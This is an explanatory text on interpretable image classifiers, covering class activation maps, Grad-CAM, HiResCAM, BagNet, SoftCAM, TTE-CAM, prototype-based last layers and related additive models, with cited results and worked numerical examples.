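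Miftachov and colleagues built KernelICL to make a foundation model easier to inspect. It replaces the last part of TabICL with a weighted average of the training outcomes. Suppose three past patients get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third died. The predicted risk is then 70%, and a doctor can look up all three patients. Often the weight is spread over many more cases, so Miftachov and colleagues also calculate how many cases a prediction effectively relies on, which is 2.8 in this example. On 55 TALENT datasets, KernelICL was about as accurate as existing foundation models. But as with ProtoTree's patches, an opaque network determines which cases count as similar.

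GAMformer, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses in-context learning to produce a GAM. It takes the training table and outputs every feature's shape function in a single pass, without backfitting or boosting. The result is an ordinary GAM, with exact plots and the usual limits, but the fitting process is opaque. With backfitting, an analyst can trace each adjustment to the cases that caused it. A GAMformer curve also depends on the network's pretraining, and the plot does not show how much.

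## Global average pooling and class activation maps

Location is usually the interpretable part of an image classifier, but older convolutional networks obscure it just before they classify. They pass the last feature maps to fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values from all positions. After two or three such layers, an analyst can no longer trace a class score back to a place in the image. These layers are also large. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of VGG-11, which needs a 25,088 by 4,096 weight matrix at this point, with over 100 million weights that take up almost 400 MB.

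In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) removed the fully connected layers, mainly to reduce overfitting. The last layer of their network produces one feature map per class. Global average pooling (GAP) replaces each map by its mean, and a softmax turns the means into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each by the total. The averaging step has no weights, so it can't fit noise. It also ignores position, which makes the prediction less sensitive to where the object is.

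Each map now has to detect a whole class. Lin and colleagues thought an ordinary convolution, which computes one weighted sum per position, was too simple for this, so they slid a small multi-layer network across the image instead. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 for both designs. Dropout, the standard remedy for overfitting at the time, switches off random units during training.

| Last step | Small networks | Ordinary convolutions |
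|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 11.59% | 17.56% |
| Fully connected with dropout | 10.88% | 15.99% |
| GAP | 10.41% | 16.46% |

GAP misclassified about 50 fewer of the 10,000 test images than dropout in one design and about 50 more in the other, so it seems to control overfitting about as well as dropout. When Lin and colleagues plotted the final maps, the strongest activations were roughly where the object was, although they had trained the network only on class labels.

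### From the average to a map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, dropped the requirement of one map per class. Their networks average 1,024 feature maps, and a single layer of weights combines the averages into class scores. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at a location, $N$ the number of locations, $w_k^c$ the weight of map $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant. The score is

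$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)}_{M_c(x,y)}$$

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so one can do them in either order. Weighting first gives the class activation map (CAM), $M_c(x,y)$, and the score is the mean of this map plus a constant. (Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero and use totals instead of means, which only changes the score by the factor $N$.)

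Take two invented feature maps with four locations each, and a class "cat" with the weights 2 and −1:

| Location | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Averaging first gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, the same as the mean of the last column. The top left raised the score most, and the top right lowered it. The map requires no second model because it is the network's own last step, computed in a different order. The layers that produce the feature maps are still as opaque as before. One could also split the score by feature map, with 4 from the first and −1 from the second, but then the reader would need to know what each of the 1,024 maps responds to.

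The map explains the score, which is not quite the same as explaining the probability. Suppose "dog" has the weights 0 and 1, and so a score of 1. The odds of cat against dog are $e^{3-1}$, or 7.4 to 1. Now add 2 to both classes' weights for the second feature map. Both scores rise by 2 and the odds stay the same, but the top right of the cat map goes from −4 to +4. The same predictions are thus compatible with different maps, much as correlated features allow different curves in an additive model. Subtracting the dog map from the cat map avoids the problem, because the difference is 8, −8, 4 and 4 in both versions. (A penalty on squared weights also settles the matter, by favouring the version in which each feature map's weights average zero across the classes.)

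Published heat maps usually lose more information, because people tend to cut off the negative values and rescale each map so that its brightest cell is 1. A bright spot can then belong to a class with a low score, and readers can't compare brightness between images.

### The original experiments

Zhou and colleagues modified three well-known networks. They removed the final layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 feature maps followed by GAP, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. The table gives the top-1 error, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong:

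| Network | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| AlexNet with two extra convolutional layers | – | 44.9% |

Not all of these losses come from GAP. GoogLeNet already ended in GAP, and its error rose because Zhou and colleagues removed further layers to get a map of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. In AlexNet, the fully connected layers had apparently contributed a lot to accuracy, and adding two convolutional layers made up for most of what was lost by removing them. Later networks such as ResNet and DenseNet already have the structure that CAM requires, as Draelos and Carin (2020) note in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. For those networks, using CAM at the standard resolution does not reduce accuracy.

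To test whether the maps locate objects, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They did this for the five most probable classes and counted an error if no guess had both the right class and a good enough box. The modified GoogLeNet had an error rate of 42.9%. A more elaborate rule, which combined tight and loose boxes for the top three classes, reduced it to 37.1%. GoogLeNet trained on true boxes, the closer comparison, had 26.7%. AlexNet trained on true boxes had 34.2%, so 37.1% was still impressive for a network that had never trained on a box. The researchers chose the elaborate rule because it improved results on validation images, and measuring that improvement required the true boxes for those images.

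They compared average pooling with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map. Every part of the object that supports the class raises the score under average pooling, whereas responding to a second part adds nothing under max pooling. Classification errors were similar, at 35.0% for average pooling and 35.6% for max pooling, while localization errors on the validation images were 43.0% for average pooling and 45.3% for max pooling. The finer grid seems to have mattered more, since the original GoogLeNet, with a 7-by-7 map, had a localization error of 49.3%.

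The maps also differ between classes, unlike the husky and flute heat maps that Rudin criticised. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

### What the average cannot distinguish

GAP averages each feature map separately, so rearranging the values within a map leaves every score unchanged. In the example, moving the 4 in the second feature map from the top right to the top left would change the cat map to 4, 0, 4 and 4, but the score would still be 3. The last step therefore can't represent a rule such as "an eye above a mouth" if the eye and the mouth appear in separate feature maps. In terms of additive models, it allows no interactions between locations. Small objects are also at a disadvantage. An object that activates only one cell of a 14-by-14 map adds 1/196 of that cell's value to the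 score.

These limits apply to the last step, not the whole network. An earlier layer can respond to an eye above a mouth and produce one activation for "face", which GAP then averages across positions. If the receptive fields are wide enough, the feature maps can encode almost any spatial arrangement before averaging. This helps accuracy but makes the class activation map harder to interpret.

### What a bright cell means

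Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, show that the score is an average of separate classifications, one for each cell's receptive field. A bright cell therefore means there is evidence for the class somewhere in its receptive field. When the map is laid over the image, though, the cell covers only a small patch, about 16 by 16 pixels for a 14-by-14 map of an image 224 pixels wide.

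The receptive field can be far larger than that patch. Zhou and colleagues kept 13 convolutional layers and four pooling layers of VGG-16 and added another convolution. The resulting receptive field is 228 pixels wide, slightly wider than the image. A cell near the middle can depend on almost every pixel, and even a corner cell can depend on about 30% of the image.

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence, which is presumably why the maps so often fall on the object. But the equation for the score doesn't guarantee this. A cell over a duck could be bright because of water at the edge of the picture, and the values in the map would still add up exactly. To find out, one has to change the water and run the network again. (Some architectures avoid the problem by restricting the receptive fields or by training the map directly.)

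The maps can also change when the image barely does. Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, trained a small network with GAP on traffic signs and looked at the 15 brightest locations in the map for a "no entry" sign. They proved that these locations stay the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.0009, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.002 replaced one of the 15, and an attack with a limit of 0.07 left only three. The map is still a faithful and exact account of the network's last step, so the instability must come from the feature maps used to compute it.

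### Grad-CAM

A network with several fully connected layers has no single weight for each feature map, and therefore no CAM. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients instead. It computes how much the class score would change with a small change in each value of a feature map, and averages this over all locations to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative cells to zero. In a network with GAP, the gradient is the same at every location, so the result is the ordinary CAM apart from the scale and the missing negative values. In other networks, the weighted values no longer add up exactly to the class score, because the gradients have been averaged. Suppose a feature map has two cells with the values 1 and 3, and a fully connected layer gives them the weights 2 and 0. The score is 2, all from the first cell. But the average gradient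 is 1, so Grad-CAM shows 1 and 3, with the higher value at the cell that contributed nothing.

Grad-CAM became popular because it needs no retraining. With Grad-CAM, VGG-16 keeps its original top-1 error of 30.4%, compared with 33.4% for the GAP version that CAM requires, and the two methods localize objects about equally well. Draelos and Carin propose an alternative, HiResCAM, which multiplies each feature-map value by its own gradient before adding. In the example, this correctly gives 2 and 0. HiResCAM is exact for any network with a single fully connected layer after its last feature maps, but with more layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to be exact.

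People may still prefer the less faithful map. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, each pair for the same network and image. For most kinds of object, the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the one focused on the object. On chest scans, however, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a finding in the lungs, while HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM-based methods they studied could still assign high scores to that part.

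### How researchers measured progress in localization

A classifier's map often highlights only a small, distinctive part of the object (*CAM Back Again*, 2024). Zhou and colleagues' map for "hen", for example, highlights the head. This is a defect if the goal is to draw a box around the whole hen, so researchers spent years trying to spread the maps out, for instance by hiding the most distinctive parts during training. In published results on a dataset of bird species, the share of images with the right class and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

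Choe and colleagues found that most of this progress was an illusion. Some methods mainly changed the range of values in the map, so a fixed threshold suited them better than it suited CAM. Researchers had also chosen thresholds and other settings by looking at images with known boxes, sometimes in the test set. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of labelled images for tuning, and used the best threshold for each. They tested CAM and five later methods with three networks:

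| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob in the centre of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best result for each network | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on the labelled images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

(The first two columns give the percentage of images with a good box when the method knows the class. The third scores individual pixels.)

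On average across everything tested, the best of the later methods was 0.2 points ahead of CAM. In the first row, a blob that does not depend on the image already gets more than half of the ImageNet boxes right. If five or ten labelled images per class are available, training a localization model on them works better than using them for tuning.

For some images, no threshold separates the object from the background. Pictures of ducks contain more water than feet, so a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing the feet. In that case, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, even if the map gives the correct probability for every patch. Choe and colleagues suggest adding pictures of water without ducks to the training data.

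The duck example also shows why localization is a poor test of an explanation. If the network relies on water, a faithful map should highlight the water, and its box will be wrong. Draelos and Carin therefore argue against judging an explanation's correctness by its overlap with the object. If the map is known to be exact, they would instead use the overlap to judge the network, since a low overlap suggests that the network relies on the background.

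### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Most of the many CAM variants differ only in how they weight the feature maps. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for the weighting formula that scores best on a metric the user picks. When the metric was overlap with regions marked on lung X-rays, the program found a formula whose map, in the paper's example, matched the marked region better than the maps from established methods did. For a metric based on how the prediction recovers as the map's brightest regions are restored to a blurred image, it found a formula close to ScoreCAM, an existing variant.

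This flexibility should worry doctors who read such maps, because a formula chosen for its overlap with expert markings can make a classifier look sensible without changing it. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics assume the network uses the marked region. The original CAM has no such choice of formula, because its weights are the ones the network uses to compute the score.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics themselves. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class. The networks classified about 99% of the images correctly, and the researchers could reasonably assume that a correct map would cover only the shape. They then checked which metrics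 gave high scores to the maps closest to this.

Average Drop, a widely used metric, did worst. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged. On ordinary photographs, a map with 0.5 in all but two pixels did about as well as real CAM variants, presumably because the networks still recognise a darker picture. It also scored well on a composite metric that penalises large maps. Such maps scored poorly on ROAD, which replaces the most and the least important pixels in turn and compares the effects. Published rankings of CAM variants based on Average Drop therefore deserve little trust. The study provides less evidence about the original CAM, which was not among the ten methods tested. It also took the CAM variants' maps from an early stage of each network instead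 of the last layer.

Class activation maps are also coarse. In a 7-by-7 map of a 224-pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth heat map that readers see is mostly interpolation. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a dermatologist who needs to examine the border of a mole gets little help from a blob over the whole mole. Their method, RefineCAM, multiplies detailed maps from early layers by coarse maps from later ones. It did better than existing methods on a composite metric that the same researchers designed. But the product is no longer a rearrangement of the network's last step, so its values don't add up to the class score.

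## Image classifiers that compute the prediction from the map

The main weakness of class activation maps is that each cell can depend on almost the whole image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, dealt with this by shrinking the receptive fields. Their network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 kernels replace most of the 3-by-3 kernels. A 1-by-1 kernel takes input from only one position of the previous layer, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. In an image 224 pixels wide, each final activation depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, according to the version of BagNet.

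A BagNet computes 2,048 features for every patch and combines them into one weighted sum per class. A class's score is the average of its sums over all patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 ends with the same steps, but a bright cell in a BagNet's map means the evidence is inside that small patch.

Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, the share of ImageNet pictures for which the right class is among the five most probable. BagNets reached 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. Before deep learning, models that counted hand-designed local patterns reached at most 75%. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 93%, so the 33-pixel limit lowers accuracy by roughly 5 points. BagNets are also slower, at around 155 images a second against 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the feature maps less.

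### An additive model over patches

Suppose that masking the front wheel in a photograph lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2, and masking the saddle lowers it by 1. In a BagNet, masking both lowers it by exactly 3, provided they are far enough apart that no patch contains parts of both. In general, if $\ell(x)$ is the score for image $x$ and the $\delta_i$ are changes to well-separated regions, then

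$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big]$$

A GAM has the same property, with features in place of regions. A BagNet also applies the same function to every patch, wherever it is. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would therefore have more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. Unlike an ordinary network, a BagNet has no layer that can detect an eye above a mouth if the two are too far apart to fit in one patch.

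One can plot the shape functions of a GAM, but not the function that a BagNet applies to its patches, because that function is a deep network that computes evidence from the 3,267 values in a colour patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The map shows exactly where the evidence is, but a reader still has to work out what in each patch produced it.

Brendel and Bethge searched the test images for the patches with the most evidence for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text was strong evidence for "book jacket", including text on T-shirts. In one misclassified picture of a cleaver, the network mistook the green edge of a cucumber for a Granny Smith apple. These interpretations are guesses based on a few extreme patches, but they are better founded than similar guesses about a class activation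 map, because nothing outside a patch can affect its evidence.

Counting the patches that favour each class works almost as well as using the amount of evidence from each patch. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each value in the 33-pixel model's maps with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, top-5 accuracy at some thresholds was within 3 to 4 points of the original.

### Whether ordinary networks also add up patches

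Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary networks do something similar, and compared them with BagNets in several ways. In one test, they checked the equation above on ordinary networks by masking a regular pattern of squares covering about a quarter of the image, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the separate effects roughly predicted the joint effect when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions.

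In another test, they masked the 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, that a heat map ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.26 with the map from the 17-pixel BagNet, and to 0.38 with the best of four post-hoc methods applied to ResNet-50 itself. The BagNet's map thus located the evidence better, even though it was computed without access to ResNet-50. For VGG-16 the difference was much smaller, 0.15 against 0.16.

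Brendel and Bethge also scrambled images with a program that rearranges local texture. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the program preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations and fails on ResNets. They conclude that deep networks improved on the older pattern-counting models mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. The tests support this conclusion fairly well for VGG-16 but less well for deeper networks.

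A simpler way to scramble an image is to cut it into squares and shuffle them. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with 800 pictures from 16 broad categories. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network kept, and the figure for 20 people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second:

| | 9 pieces, 75 pixels wide | 36 pieces, 37 pixels wide |
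|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer network | – | 65% |
| People | – | 76% |

The 83% suggests that the arrangement of large pieces matters little to an ordinary ResNet-50, as Brendel and Bethge would expect. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so shuffling might affect harder ones more. The 28% isn't evidence against Brendel and Bethge, because only about 2% of all 33-pixel patches fit entirely inside a 37-pixel piece, so the fine shuffle would also destroy nearly all the patches that a BagNet uses. Modern training made the same architecture much less sensitive to the fine shuffle, so findings about the networks of 2019 may not apply to current ones.

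### Moving the average to the end

BagNet requires a special architecture and loses some accuracy. Djoumessi and Berens (2026) designed *SoftCAM* to make standard networks interpretable without either drawback. A standard ResNet ends by averaging over locations and then computing weighted sums, and SoftCAM swaps these two steps. A layer of 1-by-1 convolutions first computes the weighted sums at every location, which gives one evidence map per class. The average of each map is then that class's score. During training, a penalty can discourage diffuse maps.

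The preprint, *Soft-CAM* (2025), tests the design on three medical tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, finding deposits called drusen in cross-sectional retinal scans, and finding pneumonia in chest X-rays. The accuracies were:

| Network | Retinal photographs | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 with SoftCAM | 91.5% | 99.4% | 95.7% |
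| VGG-16 with SoftCAM and penalty | 91.1% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50 with SoftCAM | 89.9% | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50 with SoftCAM and penalty | 89.5% | 99.6% | 94.1% |

The largest loss, about one point on chest X-rays, is roughly 25 of the 2,200 test images. It presumably reflects chance differences between training runs, because the ResNet with SoftCAM and no penalty can compute exactly the same functions as the original. As with class activation maps, averaging before or after a linear layer gives the same score.

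For the same reason, this version of SoftCAM is an ordinary network with its class activation map written into the code. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) had already described networks that end in one map per class followed by pooling. In *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018) proved that a 1-by-1 convolution before the average gives the same scores and maps as the usual order with the same weights.

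TTE-CAM makes the equivalence plain. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *TTE-CAM*, take a trained ResNet-50, copy the weights of its last layer into a 1-by-1 convolution, and move the average behind it. Nothing needs retraining. Accuracy stayed at 89.9% on the retinal photographs and 95.3% on the chest X-rays, as it had to, because the function is the same. The scores of the maps also matched those of CAM:

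| Measure | CAM | TTE-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top ten regions with marked lesions (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Confidence after masking the top regions, retinal photographs (lower is better) | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| Share of evidence inside the marked boxes, chest X-rays (higher is better) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Confidence after masking the top regions, chest X-rays (lower is better) | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

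Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge that the maps are identical to CAM's. Yet they say the conversion turns an opaque network into a "self-explainable" one, and they call post-hoc maps unfaithful while listing CAM among the post-hoc methods. Both versions of the network compute the same scores from the same feature maps, so the same map is equally faithful to both. If the converted ResNet is interpretable by construction, so was the original. The conversion does make the maps more convenient to obtain, since one pass through the network produces them for all classes without extra software.

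It also shows a weakness in Gao and colleagues' test for intrinsic interpretability, which is whether the model computes its prediction from the readable part. The converted network passes because changing a cell of the map changes the prediction, while the original fails because it never computes the map. The two networks differ only in the order of two interchangeable steps, so we can't learn much from the test about how well people can understand them.

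VGG-16 differs because its head has several layers with non-linear steps in between, so averaging before the head and averaging after it can give different results. Suppose a head subtracts 1 from its input and replaces negative results with zero, and a feature map has two cells with the values 0 and 2. Averaging first gives 1, and the head outputs 0. Applying the head first gives 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. An ordinary VGG-16 has no exact class activation map, and SoftCAM gives it one by scoring each location separately before averaging. This did not reduce accuracy on these three tasks. TTE-CAM can't convert a trained VGG-16 in this way because the old weights don't fit the new layer.

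### What the penalty changes

The other addition in SoftCAM is the penalty on the maps. If $A_c^{ij}$ is the evidence for class $c$ at location $(i,j)$, training adds to the prediction error

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i,j,c} |A_c^{ij}| + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j,c} (A_c^{ij})^2$$

The first term, called the lasso, pushes small values to zero and leaves a few bright cells. The second, the ridge, mainly shrinks large values, which spreads the evidence out. Neither penalty requires the new layer, because a training program can compute the class activation map of an ordinary ResNet at every step and penalise that.

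The chest X-rays allow a fairly clean comparison. Doctors drew boxes around signs of pneumonia. Precision is the share of positive evidence that falls inside those boxes, and coverage measures how strongly the map fills them.

| Map | ResNet-50 precision | ResNet-50 coverage | VGG-16 precision | VGG-16 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the ordinary network | 0.525 | 0.252 | 0.373 | 0.260 |
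| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.526 | 0.251 | 0.461 | 0.355 |
| SoftCAM, lasso | 0.654 | 0.182 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| SoftCAM, ridge | 0.440 | 0.316 | 0.412 | 0.396 |

For ResNet-50, SoftCAM without a penalty scores the same as Grad-CAM to within 0.001, as the algebra predicts. The lasso raises precision by 0.13 and lowers coverage, while the ridge does the opposite. VGG-16 gains even without a penalty, which fits the argument that its new head is a real change. (These scores aren't comparable with those for TTE-CAM. Grad-CAM has a precision of 0.525 here and 0.13 there, on the same dataset and type of network.)

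The reported gains are much larger on the retinal scans. With ResNet-50, the share of the 15 brightest regions that overlap a marked deposit rises from 15% for Grad-CAM to 46% for SoftCAM without a penalty and 86% with the lasso. The rise from 15% to 46% is suspicious, because SoftCAM without a penalty should be nearly the same as Grad-CAM, as it is on the other two datasets. Each of the five post-hoc methods also has exactly the same overlap scores on the scans for ResNet-50 as for VGG-16, which looks like a copying error. The scores are based on only 40 annotated scans.

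Djoumessi and Berens also measured how quickly the network's confidence fell as they masked the brightest regions of the map. On the retinal scans with ResNet-50, it fell much faster with the lasso (0.57, where lower is better) than with Grad-CAM (0.84). On the retinal photographs, the lasso did slightly worse (0.78 against 0.75). But the researchers tested each map on its own network, so a better score could also mean that the retrained network loses confidence more easily.

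Neither SoftCAM nor TTE-CAM narrows the receptive fields. In VGG-16, a cell that covers 32 by 32 pixels on the display has a receptive field 212 pixels wide, about 44 times the area, and ResNet-50's is wider still. The lasso penalizes the use of many cells, but the network can reduce the penalty by combining evidence from a large region in one cell. A sparse map could therefore be a worse guide to where the evidence is. An earlier version of the method, from 2023, guarded against this by applying the lasso to a BagNet, which uses small patches, but SoftCAM kept only the lasso. Djoumessi and Berens mention the large receptive fields as a limitation, but mainly because they make the maps coarse.

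### The class weights as prototypes

*Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) starts from the same algebra and draws a more careful conclusion. One can treat each class's last-layer weights as a prototype and the evidence at a location as a measure of similarity to that prototype. On this reading, every network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer already classifies by comparing image features with one prototype per class.

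Class weights make poor prototypes because they don't resemble the members of their class. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine between each class's weights and the averaged features of its images. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a ResNet34, the average cosine was 0.48 on handwritten digits, 0.46 on STL10 (photographs in ten classes) and 0.51 on 200 bird species. The mean of these features over each class's images would make a better prototype, with cosines of 0.88, 0.79 and 0.93 on the same datasets.

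The weights only have to separate the classes, so they can leave out features the classes share. Suppose every cat has the features (3, 1) and every dog (3, −1). The weights (0, 1) for cats and (0, −1) for dogs classify every animal correctly. The cosine between a cat and the weights for "cat" is only 0.32, because the weights leave out the first feature, which is large in both animals. The weights describe how cats differ from dogs, so a reader who takes them for a picture of a typical cat will be misled.

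Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore replace the last layer after training. For each class, a clustering algorithm called k-means divides the training images into groups with similar features and uses the centre of each group as a prototype. They compare several versions, listed here with their test accuracy:

| Classifier | Digits | STL10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
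| Nearest prototype to the averaged features | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Nearest prototype at each location, then a vote | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| The same vote, with features from earlier layers added | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

The first replacement barely lowers accuracy, but it compares whole images and so produces no map. In the third row, each location votes for the class of its nearest prototype, and the class with the most votes wins. A reader can see the votes as a coloured map and look up training patches close to each prototype. Adding features from earlier layers makes the map more detailed but lowers accuracy on the birds by another 22 points.

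The new classifier computes the vote from its map, so the map explains that classifier exactly, but it doesn't explain the original last layer, which may reach the same answer in another way. Boubekki and Clemmensen also suggest that networks seem opaque partly because people haven't reinterpreted their operations. That is true of the last step, but the features come from the same layers as before, and finding typical examples of the features doesn't explain how those layers produced them.

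### One curve per image filter

Hüls, Perschewski and Stober, in *INAM*, remove the deep feature extractor altogether. Their image-scale neural additive model computes its score in three steps:

1. A single convolutional layer slides 256 kernels across the original image.
2. For each kernel, the model keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the image.
3. Each of these 256 numbers goes into its own small network, as in a NAM, and the model adds up the outputs for each class.

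If $K_l$ is a kernel and $K_l * x$ its feature map for the image $x$, the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{256} g_{l,c}\big(\max(K_l * x)\big)$$

One can view each kernel as a picture and plot each $g_{l,c}$ as a curve. The only kernel the paper shows, from a model of handwritten digits, looks like an arch. Its curves for the digits 2 and 3 rise when the response is strong, which makes sense because both digits have an arch at the top. The position of the strongest response is also exact, because each response depends only on the part of the image under the kernel.

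The model keeps only the maximum, so five wheels would count as one, whereas in a BagNet they count five times. The model also doesn't use the patterns' relative positions, so its prediction doesn't depend on whether the arch of a 2 is above its base.

Hüls and colleagues compared the model with one other method per dataset:

| Dataset | INAM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2% | 93.9% (linear model) |
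| Tissue from colorectal cancer | 87.3% | 87.4% (earlier method from 2016) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 60.2% | 93.6% (ResNet110) |

The linear model is a weak baseline, since the ordinary network in Frosst and Hinton's study also got about 99.2% on MNIST. Matching that with one layer of kernels and a set of curves is still impressive. On photographs, the model makes about six times as many errors as the ResNet. A BagNet is also additive and ignores arrangement, yet it does well on the harder ImageNet pictures. The two models differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that a BagNet processes each patch with a deep network, while this model only takes a weighted sum of pixels. If so, most of a BagNet's accuracy on photographs comes from its deep network, which nobody can interpret.

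To explain a prediction, the model can draw each kernel that favours the predicted class at the place where it responded most strongly, weighted by its contribution. Hüls and colleagues fed the positive parts of these drawings back into the model, which assigned 82% of them the same class as the original digit. For the rest, the original prediction presumably depended on negative evidence, such as the absence of a stroke, which the drawings leave out.

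It is doubtful whether the kernels generally have a readable meaning. Two training penalties, one meant to make the kernels smooth and the other to discourage them from overlapping, had little effect in the experiments. Kernels that don't overlap can still respond to the same images, for example if one detects the top of a 3 and another the bottom. The model then has the concurvity problem of any GAM, where the data may not determine how to divide the effect between the kernels' curves. With ten classes, there are also 2,560 curves to check. The paper shows no kernels for the tissue images, where doctors might most want to read them. In a poster on the model, Hüls and colleagues leave open how to extend it to complex images without adding too many parameters.

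## Networks that compute a separate linear model for each input

Some networks keep the weighted sum of a linear model but compute new weights for every input $x$:

$$f(x) = w(x)\cdot x = \sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j$$

Each prediction is an exact sum of contributions, one per feature or pixel. A deep network computes the weights for each input, so the contribution of a patient's age can depend on the patient's other features, unlike in a GAM.

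Without further constraints, a network that computes a separate linear model for each input can represent almost any function. For any output $y$ and any input $x$ that isn't all zeros, the weights $w = yx/\lVert x\rVert^2$ give $w\cdot x = y$. The network can therefore represent any function, including exclusive-or, that is zero when all the inputs are zero. Adding an intercept removes that condition.

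The weights are also not unique. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the function $x_1 + 3x_2$, which equals 14 at the point (2, 4). The weights 1 and 3 produce 14, but so do 7 and 0, which wrongly suggest that $x_2$ has no effect. The weights therefore need some further constraint before they can be interpreted.

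### Weights that align with the input

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, add such a constraint to image classifiers. An ordinary unit computes $w\cdot x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos(x,w)$, where the cosine is 1 if the weights and the input point in the same direction. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and gives the cosine more influence:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,(\hat w\cdot x)$$

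With $B = 1$, this is a linear unit with weights of length 1. With $B = 2$, a common choice, the unit multiplies its linear output by the absolute value of the cosine, so a poorly aligned unit with a cosine of 0.3 outputs only 30% of that value.

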